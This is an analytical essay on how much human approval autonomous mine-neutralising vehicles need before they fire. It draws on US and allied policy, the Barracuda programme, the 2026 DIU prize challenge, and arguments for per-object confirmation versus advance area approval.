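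One exception covers operator-supervised systems that protect crewed ships or bases from "time-critical or saturation attacks". It was made for threats such as incoming missiles, so a planned hunt for bottom mines hardly fits. Another covers operator-supervised systems that attack materiel targets to defend deployed uncrewed vessels, and it does not require the attack to be time-critical. A navy could try to use this exception for a neutraliser that removes a mine from the path of its own uncrewed boat, but clearing a lane for tankers would be a different purpose. Both exceptions require an operator who can intervene, which is difficult with an untethered vehicle 40 metres down, where radio does not reach and acoustic links are slow and unreliable.

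A weapon needs a new review if a substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment takes it outside its earlier approval. For example, a neutraliser approved for isolated cylinders on flat sand might need a second review before working among rocks and wreckage, especially if engineers have retrained its classifier.

An uncrewed boat towing an influence sweep selects no targets and carries no weapon, so the exclusions for unarmed platforms and for systems that are not weapon systems both fit. Even if someone classed the sweep's magnetic field as force, it would be non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which can also be exempt from senior review. If the boat also carries neutralisers, it is hard to call it unarmed. The directive therefore restricts sweeping least, although no person confirms any object in that method. There is a case for this, since a sweep sets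 off only devices that respond to it and does not blow up pipes, though it can set off a mine lying beside a pipeline.

### When the search vehicle makes the choice

The four cases treat each vehicle separately, but often an unarmed vehicle's software lists the mine-like objects and a neutraliser goes to them later. If a person reviews the list, the neutraliser is semi-autonomous. If nobody does, the search software has in effect selected the targets, even though the directive does not cover the unarmed vehicle on its own.

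The dictionary's broad definition of a weapon system might cover the two vehicles as a single system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 think-tank analysis, would settle this by treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system. This seems better for minehunting, because the decision that matters can come hours before the armed vehicle enters the water. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) would keep the existing definitions but update them.

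The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Depending on the wording, this could cover software that lists contacts for attack. The Senate committee's text would put the review process into law and require operator supervision, a way to end an attack, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. A neutraliser that explodes with its target would have to transmit those records beforehand. In its summer issue, the Arms Control Association considered the Senate proposal's passage uncertain.

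American targeting doctrine has become more open to autonomy. In an April 2026 revision, the US military envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

The standards for judging such systems are unfinished. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that the Government Accountability Office found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026. The GAO also found that the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts for this work in February.

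### Britain, NATO, the Red Cross and the United Nations

Britain has no equivalent of the American categories. Its 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can be involved by supervising the weapon as it works or by setting its limits beforehand. A neutraliser that attacks on the basis of its own classification within a fixed area might therefore be acceptable in an empty stretch of sea but not near a port. The policy leaves that judgement to the people responsible for the system.

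NATO's AI strategy, which the allies adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, sets out general principles, including lawfulness, human responsibility, reliability, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The strategy does not specify when a person must approve an attack. Two allies could therefore bring the same neutraliser to a joint operation when one ally requires approval to attack each object and the other requires approval only for the area.

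In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended binding limits on autonomous weapons. States would prohibit those whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those designed or used to attack people. They would restrict the rest by target, duration, area and scale, keep them away from civilians, and require human supervision with the ability to intervene. The limit on targets would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, which include sea mines wherever they lie. By contrast, a bridge becomes a military objective only through its use, location or purpose, and software may be unable to detect when that has happened.

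Under this test, mines are among the least troublesome targets for an autonomous weapon. But the test applies to the actual object, while a neutraliser responds to a sensor image. If software classifies a pipe as a mine, the pipe is still not military by nature.

Sauer uses the same ICRC phrase to defend AI in anti-tank mines. He imagines a mine that fires only if an object looks and sounds like a tank, weighs as much as one and gives off the right heat. He argues that this mine gives people more control than the crude pressure sensor already in legal use, because it is more selective and they can switch it off remotely. A neutraliser could likewise require sonar, camera and magnetic sensor to agree. But a bottom mine offers separate sensors far less to check than a moving, hot and loud tank, because it lies still and silent and may be half buried.

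States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic reported that Britain and the United States were among the states that had resisted negotiating a binding instrument. A group of government experts had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to formulate elements of a possible instrument by consensus, so any participating state could block them. Any treaty text would still have needed ratification, so no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force at the end of 2026. States have not agreed on a definition of these weapons either, and the word "lethal" leaves room to argue that the talks do not cover a vehicle built to destroy unoccupied objects.

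### A rule of engagement for one weapon

Rules of engagement, not these policies, set the limits for a particular mission, and they are normally written for people. Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the Dutch defence ministry, wrote about this problem in a personal capacity in a 2021 chapter, *Control Through ROE in Military Operations*. He argues that the traditional system can cope with autonomous weapons but may eventually have to move from rules for operators to rules for specific weapons.

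NATO, the EU and the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in San Remo publish or keep collections of model rules with blanks for each operation. Planners could fill these blanks with values that a machine can check. Some directives already demand better evidence than the law does. Boddens Hosang gives the example of one that forbids artillery fire unless a forward observer can see the target. The equivalent for mines would be a rule against firing on sonar evidence alone.

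A rule for a neutraliser sent to the steel cylinder in the shipping lane might look like this. The values are invented.

| Element | Sample setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Inside the lane on the attached chart, and at least 500 metres from any charted pipeline, cable or wellhead | Keeps the vehicle within the force's legal authority and away from property |
| Depth | Objects on the seabed at 30 to 60 metres | Excludes moored and drifting objects, for which nobody has tested the vehicle |
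| Object type | Cylindrical bottom mines of two named types, at positions from the latest survey | Prevents attacks on anything that is merely mine-like |
| Confidence | Sonar and camera must both exceed a tested threshold; otherwise send an image and wait for an operator | Sends doubtful objects to a person |
| Time limit | Fire within six hours of launch and three days of the survey | Reduces reliance on old positions and old permission |
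| Conditions for stopping | A diver or vessel nearby, uncertain position, two matching objects within ten metres, loss of contact, or a recall order; then disarm and surface | Covers changes after approval |

A vehicle can measure depth and time fairly easily. Determining which area it is in is harder, because satellite navigation does not work underwater and errors in the estimated position grow. Object type and confidence depend on the classifier, and a threshold of 95 per cent is of little use unless tests on a similar seabed have shown how often objects with that score really are mines. Sauer asks whether one false alarm in a million would be good enough for his imagined anti-tank mine, or whether it should be one in ten million. Somebody also has to set an acceptable false-alarm rate for a neutraliser, and it should depend on what else lies on the seabed.

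A rule for a weapon must also state what people would understand without being told. Boddens Hosang notes that ROE seldom mention necessity and proportionality, because everyone understands that they apply to all use of force. A pilot who saw an unexpected cable beside the mine would probably stop and ask, but software will do so only if an engineer has designed it to. Weapon-specific rules therefore need an accompanying operator's order that states who may change the settings and who must respond when the vehicle signals for help.

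The hardest setting to choose is what the neutraliser does when it loses contact with its operator. If it must stop whenever the link fails, it may seldom finish a mission in noisy water. If it may continue, the operator cannot recall it when a diver enters the area, and so loses the power to intervene that made the system "operator-supervised".

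## The view that a person must confirm each object

Under this view, a person must approve every object separately, after the vehicle has found it and sent back a picture. Each approval covers only that object. One consequence is that a neutraliser needs no special setting for losing contact with its operator, because it may never fire without approval.

The U.S. Navy has planned its newest neutraliser, a small expendable vehicle called Barracuda, on this basis. Captain Danielle George, who then managed the navy's mine warfare programmes, told a symposium in January 2020, "It can be used autonomously, but that is not what we plan to do." Kris Osborn of the defence site Warrior Maven reported that both George and Andy Wilde of Raytheon, the manufacturer, said current doctrine requires a human in the loop for the decision to blow up a mine.

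Osborn does not name the doctrine. It is unlikely to be the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which does not require someone to approve each shot. The navy probably set this requirement itself. If so, it could drop the requirement without a change in law or Pentagon policy.

### Why ask about every object

Wilde said, "We need to have an operator validate the target." Neither Wilde nor George argued for this requirement at length, but there is a good case for it.

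The first argument for this view is about responsibility. An explosion cannot be undone, and when a charge goes off beside the wrong object, somebody has to explain why. A commander who approved a whole lane can answer for the choice of lane, software and settings, but if the software mistook a pipe for a mine, no person made that decision. If each object needs its own approval, an identifiable person makes the decision, and an inquiry can examine what was on that person's screen. This works only if the screen showed enough to decide on. An operator who gets a blurred picture and a yes-or-no prompt takes the blame without having had much control, and it would be fairer to leave the responsibility with the commander.

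Sonar also leaves a lot of doubt about what an object is, so a list of mine-like objects includes some that nobody could rule out. A camera close to the object supplies a different kind of evidence. Osborn connects Barracuda's camera with the old problem that simple mine detection methods look for objects brighter than the background and so raise many false alarms on a textured seabed.

Strictly, though, this is an argument for a second sensor, since software could read the camera picture too. The case for having a person look at it depends on people recognising mines in such pictures better than software does, or at least making different mistakes.

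The object's surroundings also matter, because a charge that is harmless on open sand could rupture a pipeline or cut a cable. A planner can give the vehicle a chart and a minimum distance from everything marked on it, but this does not protect an uncharted cable, a fishing boat that has just anchored, or a diver who went in after the vehicle left. Somebody in a control room may know about the boat and the diver, and may notice the cable at the edge of the picture. Requiring approval for each object gives that person a chance to raise the danger before the charge is detonated.

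Finally, waiting for a person to confirm an object usually does little harm. A crew defending a ship against a missile may have seconds, but a bottom mine that has lain in a channel for a month will still be there in ten minutes. Clearance is slow in any case. Defense News' *DSEI* (2019) reported that Stephen Olson, deputy head of the U.S. Navy's mine warfare office, told a London conference in 2019 that commanders look at their watches when they should pull out a calendar. In the same article, Bryan Clark, a retired submarine officer and think-tank analyst, estimated that finding and destroying mines in a single outing would cut clearance time by at least a third. That saving comes from not sending a second craft back later, and the process the article describes still includes an operator's authorisation, so the navy can save the time without removing the person.

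The argument that there is time to wait for a person's answer is strongest for bottom mines, which stay in place. A moored mine shifts on its cable as the current changes, and a drifting mine may be gone by the time the answer arrives. The neutraliser's time is also limited, because it uses battery power to hold its position in the current. Yet Barracuda's first job is against mines near the surface, according to *U.S. Navy Mine Warfare Programs* (George, 2020), a set of slides from the same symposium. The navy therefore planned to keep an operator in the loop in conditions where waiting is relatively hard.

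### The single-sortie trial of 2019

On 29 August 2019, Raytheon ran the whole sequence in Narragansett Bay, Rhode Island, during a navy technology exercise. Burgess (2019), who interviewed Wilde, gives the fullest account in *Raytheon Demonstrates Unmanned Single-Sortie Mine Sweeping for Navy*. Despite the title, the demonstration was of minehunting, not minesweeping.

A surplus river craft stood in for the navy's uncrewed boat and towed the AQS-20C, the minehunting sonar that the boat is meant to carry. In the bay, the sonar detected a moored object that the organisers had designed to mimic a mine, and software classified it. Naval News' *Raytheon Demonstrated Unmanned Mine Warfare Capability at ANTX* describes the sonar's processing as computer-aided detection and classification in real time. At this point the system had a sonar image, a position and the label "mine-like".

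For the handover, the craft then launched Nemo, a prototype of the Barracuda neutraliser. In the planned system, the boat launches the neutraliser on the same pass as the detection, from a tube of the standard size for sonobuoys, the listening buoys that aircraft drop. The neutraliser then releases a float that relays data between the two, using radio to reach the boat and sound to reach the neutraliser. The neutraliser receives the mission plan through this link and runs its own search to find the object again.

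Nemo found the object, hovered beside it and sent a picture to the control station, which then sent a command to touch the object. The touch simulated firing a shaped charge, an explosive that directs its blast in one direction. George paraphrased the prompt to the operator as "do you want me to blow this up?" Wilde told Osborn that Barracuda stops within two or three feet (60 to 90 centimetres) of a mine and sends back a picture from its camera.

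The hover makes this gate useful. An operator who approves a contact before launch is approving a position, and the vehicle may go to the wrong one of three similar cylinders. Approval during the hover applies to the object in front of the camera, so someone may notice if the vehicle has gone to a pipe by mistake. At less than a metre, however, a two-metre cylinder may not fit into one picture, so the operator may have to judge it from a stretch of rusty steel.

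Published accounts differ on whether the operator made the decision before or after Barracuda reached the object. In Burgess's account, the operator confirms that the object is a mine after Barracuda reaches it. In the Defense News version, the operator authorises the attack on sonar evidence alone, and Barracuda then enters the water to reacquire and destroy the mine by itself. George mentioned the operator's "snapshot" immediately after the software that recognised targets for the towed sonar, so that description could fit either account. Olson called the trial an example of supervisory control, in which a small group oversaw several systems that cued one another. The navy declined to give Defense News more detail.

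The sequence Burgess describes is more likely for the finished system. HigherGov's *Surface & Shallow Water Mine Countermeasures*, a summary of the navy's budget for fiscal 2026, also describes Barracuda capturing images and then communicating with operators "for engagement decisions". Both accounts may be right if an operator decides once to commit a neutraliser and again to fire it.

The trial showed that a vehicle could find an object, wait beside it and act on a command. It could not show whether requiring human confirmation prevents mistakes, because the object was a dummy mine and approval was the correct decision. Naval News credits the exercise with engaging both bottom and moored mines, but approval would have been correct for both, so an operator who approved everything would have made no mistakes. To test the confirmation requirement, the navy would have to scatter pipes, oil drums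 and rocks among the dummies and count how often operators refused permission.

### Barracuda's slow progress

Seven years after the trial, Barracuda is still in development. *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, a chapter in the fiscal 2025 report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), lists Barracuda as a future addition to the navy's uncrewed minehunting boat. The navy's best-documented permission gate is therefore for a weapon it has not yet fielded.

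The schedule for Raytheon's Barracuda mine-neutralization vehicle keeps changing. The company won the contract in 2018. In January 2024 Burgess, in *Raytheon’s Barracuda Sea-Mine Assassin Progresses in Development*, reported that Raytheon was building 128 of the 26-pound (12-kilogram) vehicles for trials and that the navy planned limited production for fiscal 2027. In April 2025 a company director still expected Barracuda to be ready for initial use in 2027, according to Fabey (2025), in *Navy League 2025*. Three months later RTX (2025), Raytheon's parent company, gave 2030 as the latest date for both limited production and initial use. A navy forecast from December 2025, which HigherGov's *Barracuda Mine Neutralization* (2025) reproduces, puts the award of a production contract worth $100 million to $250 million in early 2028.

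Tests have borne out George's remark that the vehicle could act autonomously. The director told Fabey that Barracuda's tether during trials in early 2025 only recorded data and carried no commands. By July the company had run it without a tether in open water, where it navigated, detected and identified targets by itself. RTX still describes a "man-in-the-loop" who makes the final decision. The vehicle no longer needs help to reach the mine, but the operator remains because the navy wants one.

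It is less certain how long the navy will want a person to confirm each object. Burgess wrote in 2024 that an operator confirms the mine "for now". Burgess does not explain the phrase or attribute it to anyone, but it suggests that the arrangement could be temporary.

### What the 2026 prize challenge required

The clearest public specification for a permission gate comes from the rules of a competition. On 29 May 2026, the navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, opened a $10 million challenge for equipment that could be ready for operations in under six months (DIU, 2026). The rules, set out in DIU's *MCM Modernization Prize Challenge* (2026), do not bind a commander in the Strait of Hormuz, but they specify what the navy wanted a machine to send, and to whom, before it attacked.

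The challenge had three "Tracks", each of which is a category of mission:

| Track | Task | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reacquire and neutralise mines near the surface or in the water column, down to 50 metres | Required before neutralisation |
| 2 | Search for and classify bottom mines, down to 300 metres | None specified, since the vehicle attacks nothing |
| 3 | Reacquire and neutralise bottom mines, down to 300 metres | Required before neutralisation |

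In Tracks 1 and 3, another sensor gives the vehicle the object's position. This position has a "circular error" of 5 to 10 metres, which normally means that about half of such positions lie within that distance of the real object. The vehicle must find the object again and send an operations centre enough information "for positive identification". After a person there authorises the attack, the vehicle makes its final approach and neutralises the object.

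If the rules list these steps in the order they happen, permission comes earlier than it does with Barracuda, which is already hovering within a metre of the mine when it sends its picture. An operator in the challenge might have to decide from further away.

The rules do not define positive identification or require a camera, whereas the 1996 manual specifically called for an optical system. A company in the challenge could have tried to meet the identification requirement with a sharp sonar image, which may be all that is available in muddy water. The operator would then be checking a sonar judgement against more sonar. This is a weaker check than looking through a camera, although the rules allow the software many false alarms, with a preferred rate of up to 40 per cent in Track 2.

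The rules are also unclear about how firmly the navy required approval. They list human authorisation as a "required" attribute, but the introduction to the list calls it "highly desired" that entries meet some or all of the attributes. Elsewhere the rules welcome systems "whether fully autonomous or tethered with operator-in-the-loop", which probably refers to how the vehicle travels rather than whether a person must give approval. The mission profiles for Tracks 1 and 3 both include human authorisation, and DIU tied the prize money exclusively to those profiles, so a company that left out the authorisation step could hardly have expected to win either track.

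### Three decisions per track

The most unusual rule allowed entries to require no more than three operator decisions "per track", with requests sent over degraded, encrypted links. The limit more likely applies to a whole mission of one type, because DIU uses the word "track" throughout for its mission categories. In sonar work, however, a track is often a single object that the system is following, which would allow three decisions about every mine. A little doubt remains because the rule has "track" in lowercase, while DIU capitalizes it elsewhere.

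DIU does not list the three decisions. For an attack on a single bottom mine, they could be:

1. Send the vehicle to the recorded position.
2. Confirm from its data that the object is a mine.
3. Authorise the charge.

This is only an inference, and other divisions would fit just as well. A company might combine the second and third decisions into one button and keep the last for a second attempt if the first charge failed. In Track 2, where nothing explodes, the operator might approve the search area, review the list of contacts and end the search.

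The limit becomes a problem when there are several mines. Track 1 sets a minimum of one target neutralised per sortie, but the goal is several. Suppose a vehicle or a group of vehicles finds five moored mines. If the limit covers the whole mission, the operator cannot approve each mine separately without exceeding it. The operator could approve all five from one screen, which would still count as human authorisation and might also count as selecting a "specific target group" under the Pentagon's directive. But it would not be one decision per object unless the operator studied each of the five pictures before approving them.

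A limit on decisions might also discourage second looks. An operator who is unsure about a picture should ask the vehicle to move round and take another. If that request counts as a decision, a designer has a reason to leave out the option, and the operator can then only accept or refuse. The limit is meant to reduce the burden on operators and speed up clearance, which is sensible, but it would serve that purpose better if requests for more information did not count as decisions.

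Eighty companies applied and 11 were chosen to compete, according to Ceder of Military Times. The on-water tests were scheduled for July and August at a navy site seeded with mine shapes. DIU and the navy later named BeeX, BlackSea Technologies and Vatn Systems as the three winners (Defense Daily's *DIU And Navy Award Three MCM Modernization Prize Winners*).

The navy said that the winners had proved they could locate, identify and destroy mines, though the rules called for inert payloads in the tests. Neither report lists which tracks the winners competed in, so a winner may have competed only in detection, where nobody had to approve an attack. The results therefore do not show how well any operator judged an object, or whether three decisions were enough.

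### Who identifies and who authorises

"A human in the loop" can mean several people with different jobs. In the example of the steel cylinder in the shipping lane, a sonar analyst or software classifies the object as mine-like. Someone who knows mines identifies it from the camera picture. Someone with delegated authority then decides whether to destroy it now, given the rules of engagement, the position of other vessels and any wish to recover the mine intact. The vehicle's operator sends the command.

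Identification requires skill in interpreting images and knowledge of mines, while authorisation requires knowledge of the orders and of other activity in the area. The MCM commander may know that a friendly submarine is due in an hour but be unable to tell a mine from a boiler, while a disposal specialist who is excellent at identification may not know about the submarine.

A navy can have one person both confirm that an object is a mine and order the charge to fire. This is quick, and Burgess's 2019 account describes the operator on the ship doing both. The operator can act alone only if the MCM commander has delegated the authority beforehand. Otherwise, the operator identifies the object and must ask the commander for permission to fire. Two people may catch more errors than one, but only if the second has evidence to check. A commander who hears "confirmed mine" over a headset and sees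 no picture is relying entirely on the operator's judgement.

Public descriptions rarely keep the two jobs apart:

| Arrangement | Who confirms the object | Who permits the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Barracuda, as planned in 2019 (Burgess) | Operator on the ship | The same operator |
| Prize challenge, 2026 (DIU) | Someone at the operations centre | An "operator", whose rank and place in the command are open |
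| British divers' vehicle, 2026 | Probably the vehicle's operator | Not named |
| French, Belgian and Dutch systems, 2026 | "The human operator" | The same words cover both |

Even the American plans differ on where the data should go. Fabey reports that Barracuda's images go to ships, where sailors analyse them. In the prize challenge, the boat sends data on to an operations centre, which could be on land. A more distant centre is easier to staff with specialists, but they will know less about the water around the vehicle.

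The Royal Navy divides the work between units. Baird Maritime described the arrangement in June 2026, as the support ship RFA *Lyme Bay* left for a possible mission to the Strait of Hormuz. The Mine Threat Exploitation Group uses sonar to pinpoint a suspected mine. The Diving and Threat Exploitation Group then neutralises the mine with a remotely operated vehicle, which divers control from a laptop in a small boat or a ship's compartment. The vehicle can follow preset coordinates or steering commands, and it sends back continuous video and sonar.

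Once in position, the vehicle drives a nail into the mine to attach a shaped charge. It then backs away, unreeling a firing cable, and the operator fires from a safe distance. The operator has a live view throughout the approach and can still decide not to fire after the charge is in place. But the object has to be judged a mine before the nail is driven, because a nail that can pierce a mine could also damage a pipe.

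In the Baird Maritime account, the sonar group finds a "suspected device" and the vehicle attaches its charge to an "identified mine". The account does not specify who identifies the object as a mine or who authorises the shot. The vehicle's operator, a trained diver with a camera on the object, probably makes the identification. If so, the person who confirms the mine would belong to a different unit from the one that first suspected it, which would be a useful feature of the British arrangement. The operator may fire on a superior's order or on authority delegated before the mission.

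Less public information is available for France, Belgium and the Netherlands. Revue Conflits, a French geopolitics magazine, describes a graphic that the news agency AFP published in April 2026, using information from those three navies, the British navy and four manufacturers. In the graphic, a mother ship stays outside the danger area and sends out uncrewed boats with sonar. A remotely operated vehicle places a charge against the identified mine, and the charge explodes only after the human operator confirms. The graphic combines several navies' procedures into one sequence, so it does not show whether a French operator has more freedom than a Dutch one.

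The law of armed conflict requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take care over what they hit. Confirming each object is a good way to do so, but no treaty specifically requires it for mines, so Revue Conflits overstates the law when it presents this final confirmation as a legal requirement. The magazine also expects the three countries to have systems of this design by the end of the decade, through a French programme called SLAM-F, but sharing equipment would not give their governments the same rules on who may approve an attack.

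In 2026 some American officers called for uncrewed systems that can analyse and identify a mine on board without conferring with headquarters, according to Defense Daily's *Mine Countermeasure Systems Need To Be Self-Contained, Have Onboard Data Analysis*. Such a vehicle could still stop and wait for permission. It might send a short message with the mine's type and position, which is much easier to get through a poor link than a picture. The operator would then be authorising an attack based on the software's identification, with no independent reason to believe the object was a mine.

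## The view that approval of an area or mission is enough

A vehicle that can identify a mine by itself could also attack it without waiting for permission. Under this view, a commander may allow this by approving an area, a period and a type of object in advance. For the steel cylinder in the shipping lane, the order might be to destroy every cylindrical bottom mine in the lane before dawn. The neutraliser then attacks whatever meets those conditions. Nobody looks at the cylinder before the charge fires, and the commander may learn of the attack only afterwards.

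Naval officers seldom argue for all of this in public. American officers have asked for faster clearance and fewer operators per vehicle, but neither request amounts to saying that approval of an area or mission is enough. Anyone who wants the full case has to put it together from partial arguments.

### The case for deciding in advance

A commander who approves an area may be better placed to judge than an operator. The commander's staff know what the enemy probably laid, where the pipelines run and when friendly vessels are due, while an operator who gets one picture and a prompt may know none of this. The staff can also debate it for a day before the launch.

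Militaries also use many weapons that they cannot call back. McFarland (2022), in *Minimum Levels of Human Intervention in Autonomous Attacks*, observes that some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard for human intervention, but that states often tolerate less in practice. Crews cannot guide every missile in flight, and mines may lie unsupervised for long periods. These examples give the view only limited support, because someone normally chooses a missile's target before launch, and mines, which do select their own targets, are a poor example of careful targeting.

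The argument about time is stronger. In a war, waiting for a person to confirm each object can do more harm than those who want that confirmation assume. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, said in March 2026 that finding and destroying mines takes so long that it leaves the clearing force vulnerable, according to Deccan Herald's *Strait of Hormuz mines*. In the same article, Bryan Clark, the retired submarine officer, expected clearing the strait to take two or three weeks and thought that ships and airborne drones might have to protect the crews. While a neutraliser waits for an answer, its mother ship and escorts may have to stay within range of missiles, so asking about every object can endanger sailors in order to protect a pipe.

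Approving each object also limits how much a navy can do at once. Clark told Defense News in 2019 that once people are out of the minefield, a navy can search as large a field as it has vehicles for. That is true only if operators can judge objects as fast as the vehicles find them. Suppose twenty vehicles each find an object worth attacking every ten minutes, and an operator needs five minutes to judge one. The vehicles send 120 requests an hour and each operator can answer twelve, so the navy needs ten operators who do nothing else. With advance approval, it might need one or two people to watch for trouble.

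In some places, a request for permission also can't get through. AFCEA's *Autonomous Systems May Take Man Out of Minefields for U.S. Navy* (2026) quotes Rear Admiral Mark Behning, who directs undersea warfare on the U.S. Navy's staff, as saying in February 2026 that the lack of persistent communications and navigation underwater "really drives the need for a very exquisite, reliable autonomy". Behning was talking about large vehicles on long missions, not neutralisers, but a neutraliser that needs permission to fire is useless wherever the link is down.

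A rule set in advance is also easier to test than an operator's judgement during a mission. A navy can run the rule on old sonar and camera recordings, count the harmless objects a vehicle would have attacked under it, and tighten the rule before launch.

### How far the American proposals go

The remark closest to this view comes from Captain Robert Baughman, who directed mine warfare at the U.S. Navy's development command for surface and mine warfare. He told an industry webinar that with onboard processing and good target recognition, "we can neutralize the mine immediately" (Burgess, 2021, *Mine Warfare Director*).

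Baughman did not call for a machine that fires on its own judgement, though the remark sounds like that when taken alone. Much of the talk was about getting information to people sooner. He wanted vehicles to report suspected mines during the mission, or at least as soon as the crew recovered the vehicles, and he asked industry for links that could carry good data back to the ship. He was complaining about a routine in which 20 hours of searching led to another 20 hours of analysis. A neutraliser that showed an operator a picture and fired a minute later would have resolved that complaint.

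Captain Chris Merwin, who also served as the command's mine warfare director, went a little further. Defense Daily reported that he told another industry event the goal was one underwater vehicle that searches, recognises a mine with onboard AI, goes back to verify it and puts "a neutralizer on the spot". He listed no step for a person, but a vehicle can place a charge without firing it, as the British divers' vehicle does. Merwin also wanted the software to alert operators right away, and he said that only the old Avenger-class ships could then detect and destroy a mine in a single outing. Those ships had crews aboard, so doing both in one outing doesn't require people to give up the decision to destroy the mine.

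Stephen Olson's argument in 2019 was about staffing. Defense News interpreted his account of that year's trial to mean that a few operators might one day oversee groups of robots, but its article still described an operator authorising the attack. One team can supervise many vehicles and still approve every object, provided the objects don't come in too fast for it to review.

Researchers on American minehunting methods have proposed giving a vehicle a representation of the commander's intent and the authority to adapt its sensor processing, plan and behaviour with little supervision. The navy's planning tools depend instead on intelligence and assumptions fixed before the mission. Under the proposal, a vehicle that found the seabed rougher than expected might run its search lanes closer together. Authority to change a search pattern is very different from authority to fire, though a navy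 used to granting the first might find the second easier to grant. The researchers expected some resistance even to the adaptive search and recommended introducing it in steps.

Engineers sometimes use bolder language. Liss, Nguyen and Mattern, in *Advantages of Automatic Target Recognition Multi-Vehicle Synergy in Underwater Environments*, define target recognition as technology that lets vehicles "identify, classify, and take actions on specific targets without human intervention". They want swarms of such vehicles, so that a mission can continue if one vehicle fails. "Take actions" could equally mean detonating a charge or turning round for a closer look.

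All of these people wanted to save time, but dropping the approval would often save little of it. Suppose Baughman's 20-hour search finds 40 objects worth attacking, and an operator spends three minutes on each. Approval would then add two hours to the 20 hours of analysis. Clubic's *Thales lance un système capable de traquer des mines sous-marines* (2026) reports a claim by Thales, a French defence company, that its Mi-Map software analyses sonar images in a quarter of the time a conventional system needs. At that ratio, the analysis would shrink from 20 hours to five with an analyst still in charge. Approval causes much more delay when a vehicle has to wait for a link or a busy operator than when the operator is already looking at the picture.

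### The comparison with minesweeping

The best precedent for approving a whole area is minesweeping, in which nobody identifies the mines first. Navies have swept mines for generations, and they now do it without a crew in the minefield. According to DefenseMirror, the Royal Navy's uncrewed Sweep system sets mines off at a safe distance while people control it from land or sea. On this view, if sweeping is acceptable, a neutraliser should not need permission for each mine.

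Only a working mine responds to an influence sweep, so the explosion itself proves that the object was a mine. A neutraliser carries its own explosive to whatever object the software selected, and the charge goes off even if that object is a pipe. Both methods can miss mines, but only a neutraliser can be sent to a pipe by mistake.

A mechanical sweep is a closer match, because its wire cuts loose anything moored, which could be a scientific instrument. But the crew can still identify the object after it floats up and before they destroy it.

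Minesweeping is a fair precedent for deciding in advance where and when explosions are acceptable. Nobody can choose which mines explode in a sweep, so a commander has to check the charts, keep divers out of the water and warn shipping before it begins. Navies trust commanders to do this for a whole area at a time. They could trust them in the same way with neutralisers, which, unlike a sweep, can leave alone any mine beside a pipeline. But minesweeping is not a precedent for letting software decide what is a mine, because software doesn't make that decision in a sweep.

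### Explosive breaching on land

Armies also have a precedent. To get troops across a minefield under fire, engineers can launch a rocket that drags a long hose of explosive over the ground, then detonate the hose to clear a lane about 100 metres long without identifying a single mine. The French Army has a 10.7-tonne robot that clears an entire minefield while the sappers stay away from it, according to Clubic. Shephard's *Eurosatory 2026* (2026) describes a system made by the British firm Pearson Engineering that locates scattered mines from drone images so that uncrewed equipment can deal with them.

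The explosive hose destroys whatever lies in the lane, mine or not, so it resembles a neutraliser more than a sweep does. But the engineers approve one short strip of ground, often in plain view, at the moment they need it and when delay may get people killed. A neutraliser might work through several square kilometres of murky water for hours after the commander's approval. The practice on land therefore supports advance approval for a small area and a short time during a battle. Civilian deminers, who are not under fire, generally investigate each suspected mine.

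### Designs in between

A navy could also let the machine make some judgements and leave others to people. Navies have published little about such designs, so any assessment of them rests on reasoning rather than test results.

In batch approval, an operator reviews the contacts from a survey and approves a dozen together. If the operator studies every image, a person still decides whether each object looks enough like a mine, but the software judges whether the object in front of the neutraliser is the one on the list. *Automatic target recognition for mine countermeasure missions* proposes onboard recognition for vehicles returning to a contact, because the sonars that search quickly show less detail than the cameras and forward-looking sonars that vehicles use close up. The operator also loses the chance to notice that something has changed since the survey. If the operator only glances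 down the list, the software is left to classify the objects as well, though the log will still record twelve human approvals.

Under a veto period, the neutraliser announces that it will fire in ten minutes and does so unless somebody objects. The software judges whether the evidence is good enough, and the operator decides only whether to intervene. An operator who stays silent may have agreed, but may also have been dealing with another vehicle or never have received the message. A designer could reduce this problem by starting the countdown only when the operator's station acknowledges the picture, so that the neutraliser would not fire if the link were dead. Even then, the acknowledgement would show only that the picture reached the screen, not that the operator looked at it.

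Another possibility is to let the machine attack only above a set confidence level and send everything else to a person. The software then identifies the clear cases, while people judge the doubtful ones, which tend to come with the worst pictures. The commander who sets the level accepts some mistakes without knowing which objects will be misidentified. If 40 objects score at least 95 per cent, and the scores are accurate, up to two of them on average will be harmless. A commander cannot set the level from an overall figure such as the 99 per cent accuracy that Thales advertises for Mi-Map, because it is an average and an easy seabed can raise it.

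The navy could instead confine automatic attacks to a surveyed area. It would map a stretch of lane thoroughly, identify the harmless objects, keep divers out, and let the neutraliser attack any new mine-like object that appeared there. People would judge the surroundings and the old objects in advance, leaving the software to judge only the new ones. This suits a route that an enemy keeps trying to mine again. According to the U.S. military, as reported in *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026), on 30 August 2026 American forces struck launchers on Iran's Larak Island that were preparing to fire mines into the strait. In a lane that the navy had mapped the week before, a new cylinder would be more suspicious than an old one. It could still be something that fell off a ship, and that becomes more likely as the survey ages.

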